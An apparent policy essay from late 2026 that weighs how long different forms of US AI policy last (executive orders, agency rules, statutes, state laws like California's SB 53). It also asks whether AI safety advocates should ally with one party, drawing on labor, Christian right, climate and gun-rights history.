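AI policy also had little to do with how people voted. CBS News' *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years* (2026) attributed the change in the House to discontent over the cost of living, and Stanton and Bickerton also mention fuel prices and Trump's unpopularity. Republicans may win back some of the voters they lost if prices fall, without anyone changing their AI policy, but they could lose in 2028 if prices stay high, even with an AI policy that most voters like.

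### The succession and the odds for 2028

Before the midterms, Vance was the favorite for the Republican nomination, but not overwhelmingly. On October 20, *JD Vance and Marco Rubio Are Both Losing Ground in 2028 Race* (Stevenson, 2026) reported that the prediction market Polymarket gave him a 43.8% chance, down from about 53% in early September, and gave Secretary of State Marco Rubio 15.1%. The other candidates shared the remaining 41% or so, and most had very low odds individually.

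The election made Vance's position worse. Political Wire's *JD Vance Grapples with His Future* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that some of his allies told him they no longer believed any Republican could win in 2028. Less than a week later, the Washington Post's sources said he was still more likely to run than not, according to Political Wire's *JD Vance Still Likely to Run for President* (2026). The day after the vote, Charles (2026) reported in *Ron DeSantis Surges in Prediction Markets As 2028 Presidential Contender* that DeSantis, Florida's governor, had risen in prediction markets for the nomination.

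The choice between Vance and DeSantis matters for AI policy. Vance has close ties to the tech right, while DeSantis has pushed for state rules on AI and opposed federal preemption. An advocate who spent four years earning the trust of Vance's circle might find that those ties help little, or even hurt, in a DeSantis administration.

On November 4, Polymarket gave Jon Ossoff, the Democratic senator from Georgia, an 18% chance of winning the presidency in 2028, the highest of any candidate. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Odds Put Ossoff Ahead in Early 2028 Presidential Field* (2026) reported that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was four points behind him and that he also led Vance. Ossoff's chance had been 10.5% the day before, so these odds are at best a rough guide to an election two years away.

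It does contain a clue about the parties, however, because traders in the same market gave Ossoff a 24% chance of the Democratic nomination. He is very unlikely to become president without it, so they were implying that he would win about three times in four if nominated (18 divided by 24). That would leave a Republican opponent with roughly a 25% chance. This figure applies only if Ossoff is the nominee, and traders may have been overreacting to a landslide. But it falls within the historical range, and a Republican chance of about 30% seems a reasonable working estimate.

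If the Republicans' chance of winning the 2029 to 2033 term (p) is 0.3, the model's unweighted value of an alliance with them in that term falls from −0.10 to −0.15. The value would reach zero only if their chance of winning were 0.6, twice what it seems to be.

By the same figures, a Democratic alliance has a slightly negative value over the next term and the years after it, though many advocates will now be tempted by one. If the gains and penalties are the same as for the Republicans, a 70% chance of power makes the next term worth +0.05. But the 2030 midterm would probably cost a new Democratic president seats in Congress, and after 2033 the party's chances return to about even, which makes the value −0.05. Greenblatt's weights put 25% of the important decisions in the next term and 60% after it, so the total for those two periods is about −0.02.

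## Which AI policies survive a change of party?

Neither party is likely to govern for long without interruption, so on most assumptions an alliance with either is a poor long-term investment. But an advocate doesn't need a government to stay in power if the policy it adopted survives. A policy's legal form matters a great deal because it determines who can undo the policy and how difficult that is.

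| Kind of policy | Who can undo it | What they have to do | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The next president | Sign a new order | Biden's 2023 order, revoked after less than 15 months |
| Agency rule | The agency under new leaders, or Congress | Usually propose a new rule, take comments and give reasons | The chip export rule of January 2025, dropped after four months |
| Agency with no statute behind it | The department it belongs to | Rename it, redirect it or cut its staff | The AI Safety Institute, renamed after 19 months |
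| Federal statute | Congress and the president | Pass another statute, usually with 60 Senate votes | The National AI Initiative Act, in force since 2021 |
| State law | The state, or Congress | Repeal it, or preempt it with a federal statute | California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
| Company commitment | The company | Announce a change, or quietly stop | The voluntary safety commitments of 2023 |

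Courts can also strike down any of these except the last.

### Orders, rules and agencies

Presidents leave many of their predecessors' executive orders alone. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) studied the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013 and found that an order's lifespan depends on both its own features and the political climate after it is issued. According to the manuscript *Between Two Fires*, presidents later revoked 31% of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013, amended 21%, and never altered half.

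These averages include many orders that nobody had a reason to fight over. New presidents start with the ones they most dislike. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's when he took office in 2017. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the AI order.

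Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents powers over industry, to make developers of advanced AI share their safety test results with the government. Brookings warned before the 2024 election that this was one of the only binding transparency requirements on these companies, and that it would end if the order was revoked. Conservatives considered this use of the act an abuse, but Trump revoked the order before any court had to rule on it. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a regular rule on reporting, which would have taken longer to repeal, but it didn't finish the rule before Biden left office.

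An agency normally has to repeal a rule the same way it made it, by publishing a proposal, inviting comments and giving reasons that a court can review. Courts can require adequate reasons even when the policy isn't a formal rule. In 2020 the Supreme Court stopped the first Trump administration from ending a program, created by memo, that protects immigrants who arrived as children, because officials had not explained the decision properly.

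The chip export rule, known as the diffusion framework, had little of this protection. The Commerce Department issued it on January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office. The rule sorted countries into three groups and capped how much advanced computing power most of them could buy. Export controls are exempt from the usual comment procedure, and companies did not have to comply until May 15. On May 13 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it.

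Rules finished late in a presidential term are also easier to cancel, because the Congressional Review Act lets a new Congress overturn them by simple majorities, with no filibuster, if the president signs. Advocates who want a rule from the present administration to outlast it should therefore aim to have the rule finished by about mid-2028.

The AI Safety Institute survived in a different form. The Biden administration created it within the Commerce Department in November 2023 to test advanced models and develop standards. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to focus on national security risks and foreign models, and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. It continued to test American models under voluntary agreements.

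Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that federal agencies were more likely to close once the party that created them lost power. Of 426 agencies created after 1945, 251 (59%, though Lewis gives 62%) had closed by the end of 1997. A president from the other party raised an agency's risk of closure in a given year by about 67%. The risk more than tripled if one party controlled the White House and the House of Representatives when it created the agency, and the other party then controlled both. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action.

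However, Lewis didn't count an agency as closed if it had only changed its name, so by that standard the institute probably never closed. Lewis also found that when agencies did close, their functions usually moved elsewhere. Putting the institute into a statute would make it harder to abolish, but a new secretary could still change its priorities.

### Laws that Congress passes

One AI policy that Brookings mentions, the American AI Initiative, has survived two changes of party. Trump created this plan for research, training and standards by executive order in 2019. Congress later wrote it into law as part of a defense bill, which Trump vetoed for unrelated reasons and Congress passed over his veto. Restrictions on selling advanced chip technology to China have also lasted, although they rest on agency rules. They began in Trump's first term, Biden tightened them, and Trump has since loosened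 them without abandoning them. A policy that both parties want can survive in a fairly weak legal form.

Statutes can also fail. In an interview with Matt Grossmann, the political scientist Eric Patashnik described a study of federal programs by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell. It found that in each of its first ten years, a new program has a 4–5% chance of being changed or ended, and about a 1% chance of being ended outright. About 15% end within 20 years. Programs that survive their first decade are much more likely to continue unchanged.

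A program with a 4.5% chance of being changed or ended each year has about a 9% chance of it happening in its first two years and a 37% chance in its first ten. This is a particular problem for AI policy because Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project expect some of the most important developments within ten years, when a federal AI law passed in 2027 would still be in its most vulnerable period.

Two findings about what makes laws last seem to conflict. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that major laws go longer without amendment if one party controlled both Congress and the presidency when they passed, and that laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable. But Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, whose work Patashnik also described, found that Congress is more likely to repeal a law that passed with one party's votes than a law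 that passed with the same number of votes from both parties.

The studies measure different things. Maltzman and Shipan counted significant amendments, and Ragusa and Birkhead counted repeals. A law can also pass with votes from both parties while one of them controls the whole government. Many lawmakers may well want to adjust a compromise while few want to abolish it. An AI law passed under the coming divided government, as the bills planned for 2027 would be, might therefore be amended soon and repeatedly but still be hard to repeal. Maltzman and Shipan also found that divisive, complex laws passed under divided government are more likely to be challenged in court.

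The history of repeals is a little more encouraging. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* draws on Ragusa and Birkhead's data from 1877 to 2012, which show that major repeals are most likely when an ideologically united party returns to power after a long time in the minority. When Republicans took Congress in 1995 after decades of mostly Democratic control, a moderate increase in their unity would have roughly tripled the chance of repeal. When the majority had controlled both chambers for the previous ten years, its unity made no difference. Both parties are now very united by historical standards, but control of Congress changes so often that neither builds up a long list of old laws to repeal.

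Congress can also remove the most important parts of a law and leave the rest. It never repealed the Affordable Care Act, Obama's 2010 health insurance law, but it abolished the penalty for going without insurance, a tax on expensive health plans and a board meant to control costs. Scheffler (2024) notes that some of the provisions Congress or the courts removed had never taken effect. He partly blames "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which choices that help a law pass also make it easier to undo later. For example, delaying an unpopular provision until after the next election may win votes for the bill, but it gives opponents several years to remove the provision.

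Rushing a law may also make it less durable. *The roots of legislative durability*, a dissertation that tracked all 268,935 provisions of federal law passed between 1789 and 2012, found that the most durable ones followed lengthy deliberation. Advocates with short timelines can't wait for that, and perhaps shouldn't, but they should expect a hurried law to need fixing later.

### State laws and the attempt to override them

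A new president can't repeal a state law, which is a large part of the states' appeal to advocates who were shut out of Washington in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators gave up safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them.

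New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

Trump tried to stop such laws on December 11, 2025, with Executive Order 14365. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws that were "more than minimally burdensome", and the Commerce Department to list them, according to The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026). California had the most to lose because it had passed more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, as The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reports.

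Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) points out that Trump had no power to block state AI laws himself, though many headlines said he had done so. The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, but a president can't create a federal law by signing an order. The administration has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with an existing federal statute or with the Constitution, for instance because it burdens trade between states too heavily. Leicht expected long court battles that might leave the order with only "a vague chilling effect".

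States did not seem intimidated. Six months later they had introduced more AI bills than in the year before, The News International reports. By October 2026 Illinois had joined California and New York in passing a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, SB 53, remained in force, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements it will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

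The order may not outlast Trump's presidency, since his successor could disband the task force in January 2029. But if the task force had already won a ruling that states may not regulate the development of AI models, that ruling would still bind states under later presidents, including ones who wanted the state laws to stand.

State politics is also steadier than national politics. California, New York and Illinois have all had Democratic governors and legislatures since at least 2019, so a change of party is not the main danger there. But legislators can change their minds even when their party stays in power. In August 2025, Colorado's Democrats postponed their own law on AI discrimination before it took effect, after industry objected.

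Congress is the bigger threat to state laws. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would also bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Leicht had argued for such an exchange in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, because he expected both safety advocates and accelerationists to lose influence as more voters took an interest in AI. The exchange would replace several state laws that a president can't repeal with one federal law that a later Congress could weaken. The three-year limit would reduce this risk, since states could legislate again afterward.

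State laws can also make company commitments more reliable. The Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading developers in July 2023, but no one could enforce them. A company can revise its own policies under any government. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI said it might relax some of its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. California lets companies write and change their own safety frameworks, but they have to publish each significant change and explain why they made it, and the state can fine them for not following the framework.

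### Policies that create their own defenders

Some policies last because they create groups that would lose if the policies were repealed. Political scientists call this policy feedback. Medicare, the health program for older Americans that Congress passed in 1965, is a standard example. Doctors had opposed it, but older people soon came to depend on it and vote to protect it. Politicians of both parties now rarely dare to attack it.

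Patashnik argues in *Reforms at Risk* that reforms last when they break up the old arrangement of interests around a policy. Congress deregulated air fares in 1978 and then closed the board that had set them. Restoring the old system would have meant creating a new agency and disrupting an industry that had rebuilt its routes around free pricing.

Feedback can fail even if the party stays in power. In *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, Patashnik and Zelizer give the example of Ronald Reagan's 1986 tax reform, which removed many special tax breaks. Reagan's vice president, George H. W. Bush, succeeded him two years later, but the same coalition had lost interest in the reform, and Bush pushed for new tax breaks for companies.

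Frontier safety laws are poorly suited to creating supporters who will defend them. Patashnik told Grossmann that policies are likely to run into trouble when their benefits are spread thinly and a few groups bear large costs. A law that prevents an AI disaster benefits nearly everyone slightly, but few people will ever know it helped them. The companies that pay for it know what it costs them and can afford lobbyists. Subsidies for retraining workers, or rules that protect children, would give more people benefits they can see and a reason to defend them.

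Safety laws could still gain some organized supporters. If a law required outside testing, the testing firms would want to keep it. Companies that had paid to comply might want their rivals to have to do so too. But these groups form only if people expect the law to last, because, as Maltzman and Shipan point out, rational companies won't invest in complying with a law that they think Congress will soon repeal or revise. The administration's threats against state laws may therefore deprive those laws of some supporters who would have helped secure them, even if it never wins a case.

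An executive order can occasionally start the process. The formal model in *Persistent unilateral action* suggests that groups too weak to get a law through Congress may need a sympathetic president to act first, which can strengthen them and soften the opposition. Biden's AI order had less than 15 months to do this, but one of its thresholds carried over into state law. The order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and California and New York adopted the same number to define the models their laws cover.

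### Speed against durability

Advocates have to weigh how soon a policy can start against how long it will last.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an advocate can pursue either an order that Trump would sign in January 2027 or a statute that would pass in January 2028. The order would apply for the rest of his term, with a 30% chance of surviving the next term, the same as the estimated chance that Republicans keep the White House, and a 15% chance of applying to any later decision. The statute would miss half of the decisions in the present term, but it would have a 90% chance of surviving the next term and an 80% chance of applying afterward. The table uses three of the earlier sets of importance weights.

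| Weights on the present term, the next and later years | Share of decisions the order covers | Share the statute covers | Chance of winning the statute, relative to the order, at which they are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's: 15%, 25%, 60% | 32% | 78% | 40% |
| Greenblatt's, adjusted for leverage: 44%, 24%, 32% | 56% | 69% | 81% |
| Short timeline: 80%, 15%, 5% | 85% | 58% | 148% |

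With Greenblatt's weights, the statute is the better goal if it is at least 40% as likely to succeed as the order. With a short timeline, the order is better even if both are equally likely to succeed. The calculation assumes that both would have the same content. If compromise halved what the statute achieved, then with Greenblatt's weights the statute would need to be about 80% as likely to succeed as the order. With the leverage adjustment, the order would then be better even if both were equally likely to succeed.

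Allies in the White House can mostly deliver only executive orders and agency decisions, so an advocate with a long timeline needs statutes. Those require votes from the party that an alliance with the other party would offend. State laws are a partial exception, because one party can pass them alone in a state it controls and they survive a change of president.

A policy that lasts two years can be enough if it covers the period of greatest danger. If AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, a requirement to test models before release could provide most of its benefit before January 2029. The same is true of a temporary order that protects people while Congress negotiates a permanent law.

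A policy that lasts only two years can also be enough if its effects last longer. In 2015 Obama ordered police departments to return certain military equipment, including grenade launchers and tracked armored vehicles. Trump canceled the order in 2017, but the military had already destroyed much of the equipment. A short-lived AI policy could similarly pay for better security at AI companies, train government staff to evaluate models, or publish test results that no later president can make secret again.

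Other policies do little unless people expect them to last. Liability rules deter companies through the threat of lawsuits, which may take years to reach a verdict. An employee deciding whether to report a safety problem needs to know that the law will still protect them later.

Permissive policies can also have lasting effects. If the government allows a large sale of advanced chips to another country, a later president can stop further sales but can't easily get the chips back. Opponents of such a policy therefore can't safely wait until the next election to reverse it.

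## What does an alliance with one party gain and cost?

An alliance with one party can help advocates get a law passed in the first place, which those outside both parties often struggle to do. Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010 without any Republican votes, and Republicans passed the 2017 tax cuts without any Democratic votes. In both cases, groups inside the majority party had spent years making the subject a priority. A proposal that neither party opposes can still fail because no one will give up time on the Senate floor for it.

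An allied party is also useful when it is in the minority. In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a Connecticut school, a plan to extend background checks on gun buyers got 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. Republicans were the minority there, but with a few Democrats they had enough votes to block it.

Party-line laws are unusual, though. In *The Limits of Party* (2020), the political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee looked at what majority parties in Congress had tried to achieve since the 1980s. They found that the parties failed at about half of it, and that most of what they passed had considerable support from the other side. An alliance with one party can put an idea on the agenda, but it often can't supply all the votes needed to pass it.

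### How groups enter a party

*A Theory of Political Parties* (2012), by Kathleen Bawn and five co-authors, describes parties as coalitions of activists and organized interests, each with strong demands on a few issues. These groups agree on a shared program and nominate politicians who are committed to it. Most voters pay little attention, so the groups can move policy some way from what the average voter wants before voters punish the party. McCarty and Schickler (2018) write that, in this theory, successful politicians are mainly reliable agents of the groups. An older view instead treats a party as a team of politicians who adopt whatever policies will win them office.

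Groups have the most control at the nomination stage. Many House districts are safe for one party, so whoever wins that party's primary wins the seat. Primary voters also can't rely on party labels, because all the candidates have the same one. *Beyond a Reliable Vote*, which draws on a field study of open House seats in 2014, argues that the organized groups allied with each party dominate nominations. A group that helps choose a candidate has less persuading to do once that candidate is in office.

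The theory has not explained presidential nominations well since 2016, when Donald Trump won the Republican nomination with very little support from party officials. Protect Democracy's *How Did We Get Here* describes the alternative, in which ambitious politicians make the decisions but have to attend to the groups' interests. If the alternative is right, an advocate's influence is less secure, because politicians can drop a group they no longer find useful.

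The political scientist David Karol, one of Bawn's co-authors, describes three ways that parties change position. A group already in the coalition can change its mind, as unions did when they turned against free trade. A party can bring in a new group, as Republicans did with opponents of abortion and of gun control. Politicians can also experiment on "groupless" issues, where no organized group holds them to a position and they can easily reverse it. Karol found that sitting politicians who change their own positions account for more of the change than earlier researchers had thought. This is somewhat encouraging for advocates with short timelines, who may not have to wait for new politicians to replace the old ones.

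When Biden signed his executive order on AI in 2023, almost no organized groups were working on the issue. Groups have since become active on both sides, and the early ones may set positions that become hard to change, which is a good argument for joining a party soon.

Most movements that try to join a party never gain a lasting place in it. In *When Movements Anchor Parties*, Schlozman (2015) examines five prominent American movements. He defines an anchoring group as a movement that gives up acting on its own and supplies a party with votes, money and networks in return for long-term influence over the party's goals. Organized labor became an anchoring group for the Democrats, and the Christian right became one for the Republicans. The abolitionists after the Civil War, the Populists in the 1890s and the movement against the Vietnam War did not become anchoring groups.

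An alliance with one party can go badly, as it did for the Populists. Their party won more than a million votes for president in 1892. Four years later it endorsed the Democratic candidate, William Jennings Bryan, who had adopted its demand for a looser currency. Bryan lost, so the Populists had given up their independence without getting the currency policy they wanted. Within a few years their party had almost disappeared.

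According to Schlozman, a party accepts a movement only if the party's pragmatists, not just its sympathizers, believe they can keep winning with the movement in their coalition. The movement often has to drop its radicals first. Much of the work of forming the alliance falls to brokers, mid-level people with deep ties to both sides who can explain each to the other. AI policy has few such people because it is a young field.

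In *How to Take Over a Political Party*, Engler and Engler asked Schlozman whether activists should aim to become an anchor. He said a movement that wants to change the basic balance of power in American politics needs a party, while one that wants to affect "some sliver of policy" should work with people on both sides. By that standard, a group seeking mandatory tests for a few frontier developers has little reason to join a party. A group that wants to redistribute the profits of AI, or to stop the owners of AI from gaining political power, has more reason to join one.

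### Converts and traitors

Leicht's main argument against alliance is that it is hard to make credible. Officials know that every group in Washington has a reason to flatter the party in power, so they discount praise that carries no risk. To be believed, a group has to make commitments that an opportunist would avoid. These commitments usually offend the other party, so an alliance that carries little risk will probably not convince officials.

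Leicht thinks AI policy groups are especially likely to get this wrong, because many of their staff moved from San Francisco to Washington recently and few have colleagues whom Republicans already trust. He mentions groups that labeled a project "America First" only because it took place in America. Officials who might once have seen such a group as a fairly neutral source of expertise will, after a clumsy conversion, see it as a political actor but not an ally. Losing a reputation for neutrality could matter most after a serious AI accident, when officials may look for advisers with no obvious side.

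Allying with one party can turn the other against a group's ideas as well as the group itself. If Democrats come to associate a safety proposal with Republican slogans, Leicht expects them to oppose it by reflex. That would hurt everyone who supports the proposal, including groups that stayed neutral. The model of aligning and staying neutral omits this harm because the only loss it includes is the aligned advocate's loss of influence.

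Leicht's last objection is about which ideas a group develops. He thinks a policy organization should discard ideas that no Congress would ever pass, but not ideas that just had no chance in the 119th Congress, which is about to end. If a group stopped working on mandatory testing in 2025 because Republicans wouldn't accept it, it now has nothing prepared for a Democratic Congress that might pass it.

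None of this applies to groups that really agree with the party. Leicht advises them to say so plainly, and names competition with China and the dangers of overregulation as natural common ground. He also sees room to build on the populists' concern for American workers, or on trusted manufacturing, but this requires a group to change what it proposes, not just its vocabulary. AE Studio's *Making a conservative case for alignment* is one attempt to do this sincerely.

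Leicht adds that some organizations were closer to the Republicans all along but pretended otherwise under Biden, and now struggle to convince anyone that their Republican sympathies are sincere. Groups risk the same problem in December 2026. A group that starts professing Democratic values a month after the Democrats won Congress will look much like the groups that started talking about "American leadership" in December 2024.

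### Did the Biden years turn Republicans against AI safety?

Some advocates think AI safety has already been hurt once by its association with one party. In 2023 they took technical proposals to the administration in power, which happened to be Democratic, and it put some of them into an executive order that Republicans soon promised to repeal.

Advocates argued about this in a 2025 online debate with a writer from the Center for AI Policy. One participant said that Biden's adoption of the proposals was enough to create lasting Republican opposition to a fairly neutral subject, even if nobody said anything partisan. Another replied that Republicans opposed whatever Biden supported, but only weakly, and pointed to Republicans in Congress who were backing protection for AI whistleblowers. The writer had found Republican staffers open to reducing catastrophic risks, though many were waiting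 to hear Trump's official position.

The same writer had long told safety groups to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties, and thought the order was a poor trade. It made companies report the results of their safety tests, but it didn't stop them from releasing a model that did badly on them. That would have required further laws, which were harder to pass after going around Congress. The case for the order was that Congress seemed unlikely to act soon, and that reporting requirements encourage companies to fix what they have to report. Someone with a short timeline might well have made the same choice.

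*AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* instead blames the Biden administration for attaching its other causes to AI. Official guidance on managing AI risk, for instance, encouraged developers and business users to consult environmental groups and to consider equity and the planet before they released or used a system. Many Republicans concluded that "AI safety" was a progressive cultural cause or a new form of censorship, and some wanted to disband the AI Safety Institute. If this explanation is right, advocates could have worked with Biden's officials and provoked much less Republican opposition by keeping catastrophic risk separate from those other causes.

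In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, the AI researcher Ngo says he thinks AI safety would be in a much better position if it had taken a more principled, truth-seeking stance a decade ago, partly because its governance wing would then have been less likely to side with the Democrats in a way that alienated Trump's movement. A reader disagreed, writing that AI safety is doing reasonably well, with a frontier AI bill that has sponsors in both parties, and that AI will become partisan by 2028 whatever advocates do, because voters will care about it more. The reader wanted advocates to pass what legislation they can while few people are paying attention.

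Events since 2024 support the milder version of the charge. Trump revoked the order, but his administration kept the institute under another name and later restricted the release of a frontier model. In July 2025 nearly every Republican senator voted to let states keep regulating AI. These actions don't fit a lasting, general opposition to AI rules. Still, the order made its supporters' ideas easier for Republicans to dismiss. We can't know whether a bipartisan bill in 2023 would have worked better, and it might have died in committee.

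### Labor

Unions quickly gained a lot from their alliance with the Democrats. The American Federation of Labor had supported Democratic presidential candidates in 1908 and 1916 in exchange for promises to limit court orders against strikes, but the full alliance dates from the New Deal. In July 1935 Congress passed the National Labor Relations Act, which protected the right of most private-sector workers to bargain collectively. The next summer the new industrial unions, led by John L. Lewis of the mineworkers, set up a league to reelect Franklin Roosevelt. The league supplied about a tenth of the Democrats' campaign money, according to Scholars Strategy Network's *The Alliance of U.S. Labor Unions and the Democratic Party*. A federal minimum wage and limits on working hours followed in 1938.

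The biggest gain therefore came a year before the campaign in which labor was supposed to earn it. Democrats helped build the organizations that later supported them. By 1944 labor was strong enough for Sidney Hillman, who ran its political committee, to block James Byrnes of South Carolina from the vice presidential nomination. Roosevelt died the following April, and the running mate chosen instead became president.

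The Democrats lost Congress in November 1946. Less than eight months later, Republicans and Southern Democrats passed the Taft-Hartley Act over Harry Truman's veto. It made organizing harder and let states ban contracts that require workers to join a union, as about half the states now do. Truman won in 1948 with a Democratic Congress but still couldn't get the act repealed, and it remains law 79 years after it passed. According to Scholars Strategy Network, three later attempts to strengthen unions, in 1965, 1978 and 2009, failed in the Senate because supporters could not end debate.

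Labor also lost some of its best people through the alliance. As the Cold War began, the industrial unions expelled communist-led affiliates, which Schlozman says had the unions' most dedicated organizers. He thinks the alliance was worth this loss, because a movement with no place in a party risks having its priorities ignored altogether.

The air traffic controllers' union endorsed the Republican candidate, Ronald Reagan, in 1980. When its members went on strike in August 1981, he fired more than 11,000 of them and banned them from federal employment. The union had already given him its endorsement, so it could no longer use it to bargain with him.

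### The Christian right

Religious conservatives waited much longer. In the 1970s Republican voters favored fewer restrictions on abortion than Democrats did, according to surveys that Schlozman cites. Bunk's *How Conservatives Changed the Meaning of Political Parties* recounts how Paul Weyrich, a conservative organizer, began weekly strategy meetings in 1972 that came to include religious groups, business lobbies and campaign committees. He saw that opposition to abortion and homosexuality could unite Catholics with white evangelicals, many of them former Democrats. In 1973 the Supreme Court established a right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade*, which gave them a common target.

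Many evangelicals backed Jimmy Carter in 1976. Public Seminar attributes their later disappointment with him to his support for civil rights and his readiness to tax private Christian schools that existed to avoid desegregation. In August 1980 Reagan told a gathering of 15,000 conservative evangelicals in Dallas that he knew they couldn't endorse him but that he endorsed them.

In 1981 Reagan made his first appointment to the Supreme Court, Sandra Day O'Connor, whom anti-abortion groups opposed. In 1992 five justices, all appointed by Republican presidents, voted to preserve the core of *Roe*. After 12 years of loyalty and three presidential elections won with its allies, the movement had lost on the issue it cared about most. It responded by demanding much more evidence about nominees' views. Trump's three appointments provided the votes it needed, and the court overturned *Roe* in June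 2022, 42 years after the Dallas meeting.

Democrats won five presidential elections during those 42 years, and they held the White House and both chambers of Congress when the decision came, but they couldn't reverse it because federal judges serve for life. The alliance survived its party's defeats partly because elections can't easily undo its main reward, judicial appointments. Its drawback became visible later, when abortion bans proved unpopular in several conservative states. In 2024 the Republican platform dropped the party's longstanding call for national limits.

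### Climate policy

Environmentalists once did well without allying with one party. In 1990, more than 70% of voters in each party told pollsters that the country spent too little on the environment. That year, George H. W. Bush signed major amendments strengthening the Clean Air Act, which had passed with large majorities in both parties.

The parties then moved apart. Karol, in *The Growing Partisan Divide on the Environment*, describes the split largely through money and endorsements. Environmental groups now give theirs overwhelmingly to Democrats, while fossil fuel producers and much of agribusiness increasingly support Republicans. Karol (2019), in *Red, Green, and Blue*, finds that interest groups and parties change each other.

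The alliance was slow to produce results for climate policy. Bill Clinton proposed a broad tax on energy in 1993. It passed the House but failed in the Senate, and Democrats lost both chambers the next year. A bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions passed the House in 2009 but never reached a vote in the Senate. Success came 29 years after Clinton's proposal, with the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022. The act contained around $370 billion for clean energy and climate programs, by the estimates of the time. It passed with only Democratic votes, and the vice president had to break a tie in the Senate.

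Supporters of the Inflation Reduction Act had hoped its spending would make it hard to repeal. Companies put most of the new factories in Republican districts, and in August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal the tax credits that had attracted the factories. Republicans won control of the government that November. On July 4, 2025, less than three years after the act became law, Trump signed a budget law that ended the credits for electric cars that September and for home solar panels that December. To qualify for credits, wind and solar farms had to start construction within a year or be running by the end of 2027. Of the 18 Republicans, nearly all who were still in the House voted for the budget law.

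Credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and batteries largely survived the rollback, and the solar farms that companies had already built stayed in place. The vice president again had to break a tie in the Senate, so one more Republican vote against the budget law would have defeated it, but environmentalists had almost no allies left in the Republican Party.

People disagree about whether environmentalists could have kept any Republican support. Jeffrey Heninger's report *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* argues that they could have built relationships with congressional Republicans and conservative think tanks in the early 1990s, but worked with only one side. It notes that climate change is much less partisan in most other rich democracies. *A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan* finds little support for Heninger's argument in the report's own evidence, and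 doubts that the movement could have produced a Republican equivalent of Al Gore. The review suggests that the split was inevitable once policies threatened the profits of fossil fuel companies, which were powerful enough to find a party to represent them. It also suggests that without Gore and the Democrats, perhaps neither party would have done anything serious.

The review is more convincing than Heninger about causes, because he reaches his conclusion mostly by ruling out other explanations. But even if the split between the parties was unavoidable, it need not have been so complete, and a few exceptions would have been enough in 2025.

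### Gun rights

The National Rifle Association (NRA), the best-known gun owners' group, lost less by allying with Republicans. Activists who wanted the group to fight more political battles took it over in 1977, and in 1980 it endorsed a presidential candidate for the first time, Ronald Reagan. In 1986 he signed the Firearm Owners' Protection Act, which loosened federal rules on gun sales. The bill passed the Democratic-controlled House because many Democrats from rural districts voted for it.

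The gun lobby suffered its first real defeat after Democrats took control of the White House and Congress in 1993. Within two years they had passed background checks for handgun buyers and a ban on many semiautomatic rifles. The ban was limited to ten years and expired in 2004 under a Republican president and Congress. In 2005 Congress protected gun makers and dealers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, and 59 House Democrats voted in favor. That protection has remained in place under two Democratic presidents. The Supreme Court recognized an individual right to own guns in 2008 and expanded it in 2022.

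The NRA leaned heavily toward Republicans but kept enough Democratic allies to limit its losses. It continued to endorse Democrats who agreed with it, including dozens of House members in 2010. Engler and Engler mention it among the groups that have significantly influenced policy without quite becoming anchors. Few Democrats would want its endorsement today, and in June 2022 a Democratic Congress passed the first significant federal gun law in almost 30 years. The law was modest because it needed Republican votes in the Senate.

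### What the cases imply for AI

| Movement | Alliance with a party | First large gain | After the party lost power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | 1936 | 1938, or 1935 if the first labor law counts | Opponents passed Taft-Hartley within eight months, and it still stands |
| Christian right | 1980 | 2022 | Judges stayed in office and delivered the gain under a Democratic president |
| Climate | About 1993 | 2022 | Republicans cut much of the law within three years |
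| Gun rights | 1980 | 1986 | Democrats passed two major laws, and one expired after ten years |

The waits were about two, 42, 29 and six years. Someone who joins a party now and expects the decisive years for AI to end by 2031 has time only for a wait as short as labor's. The movements compared here are well known and eventually got something, so a typical alliance probably takes longer or fails.

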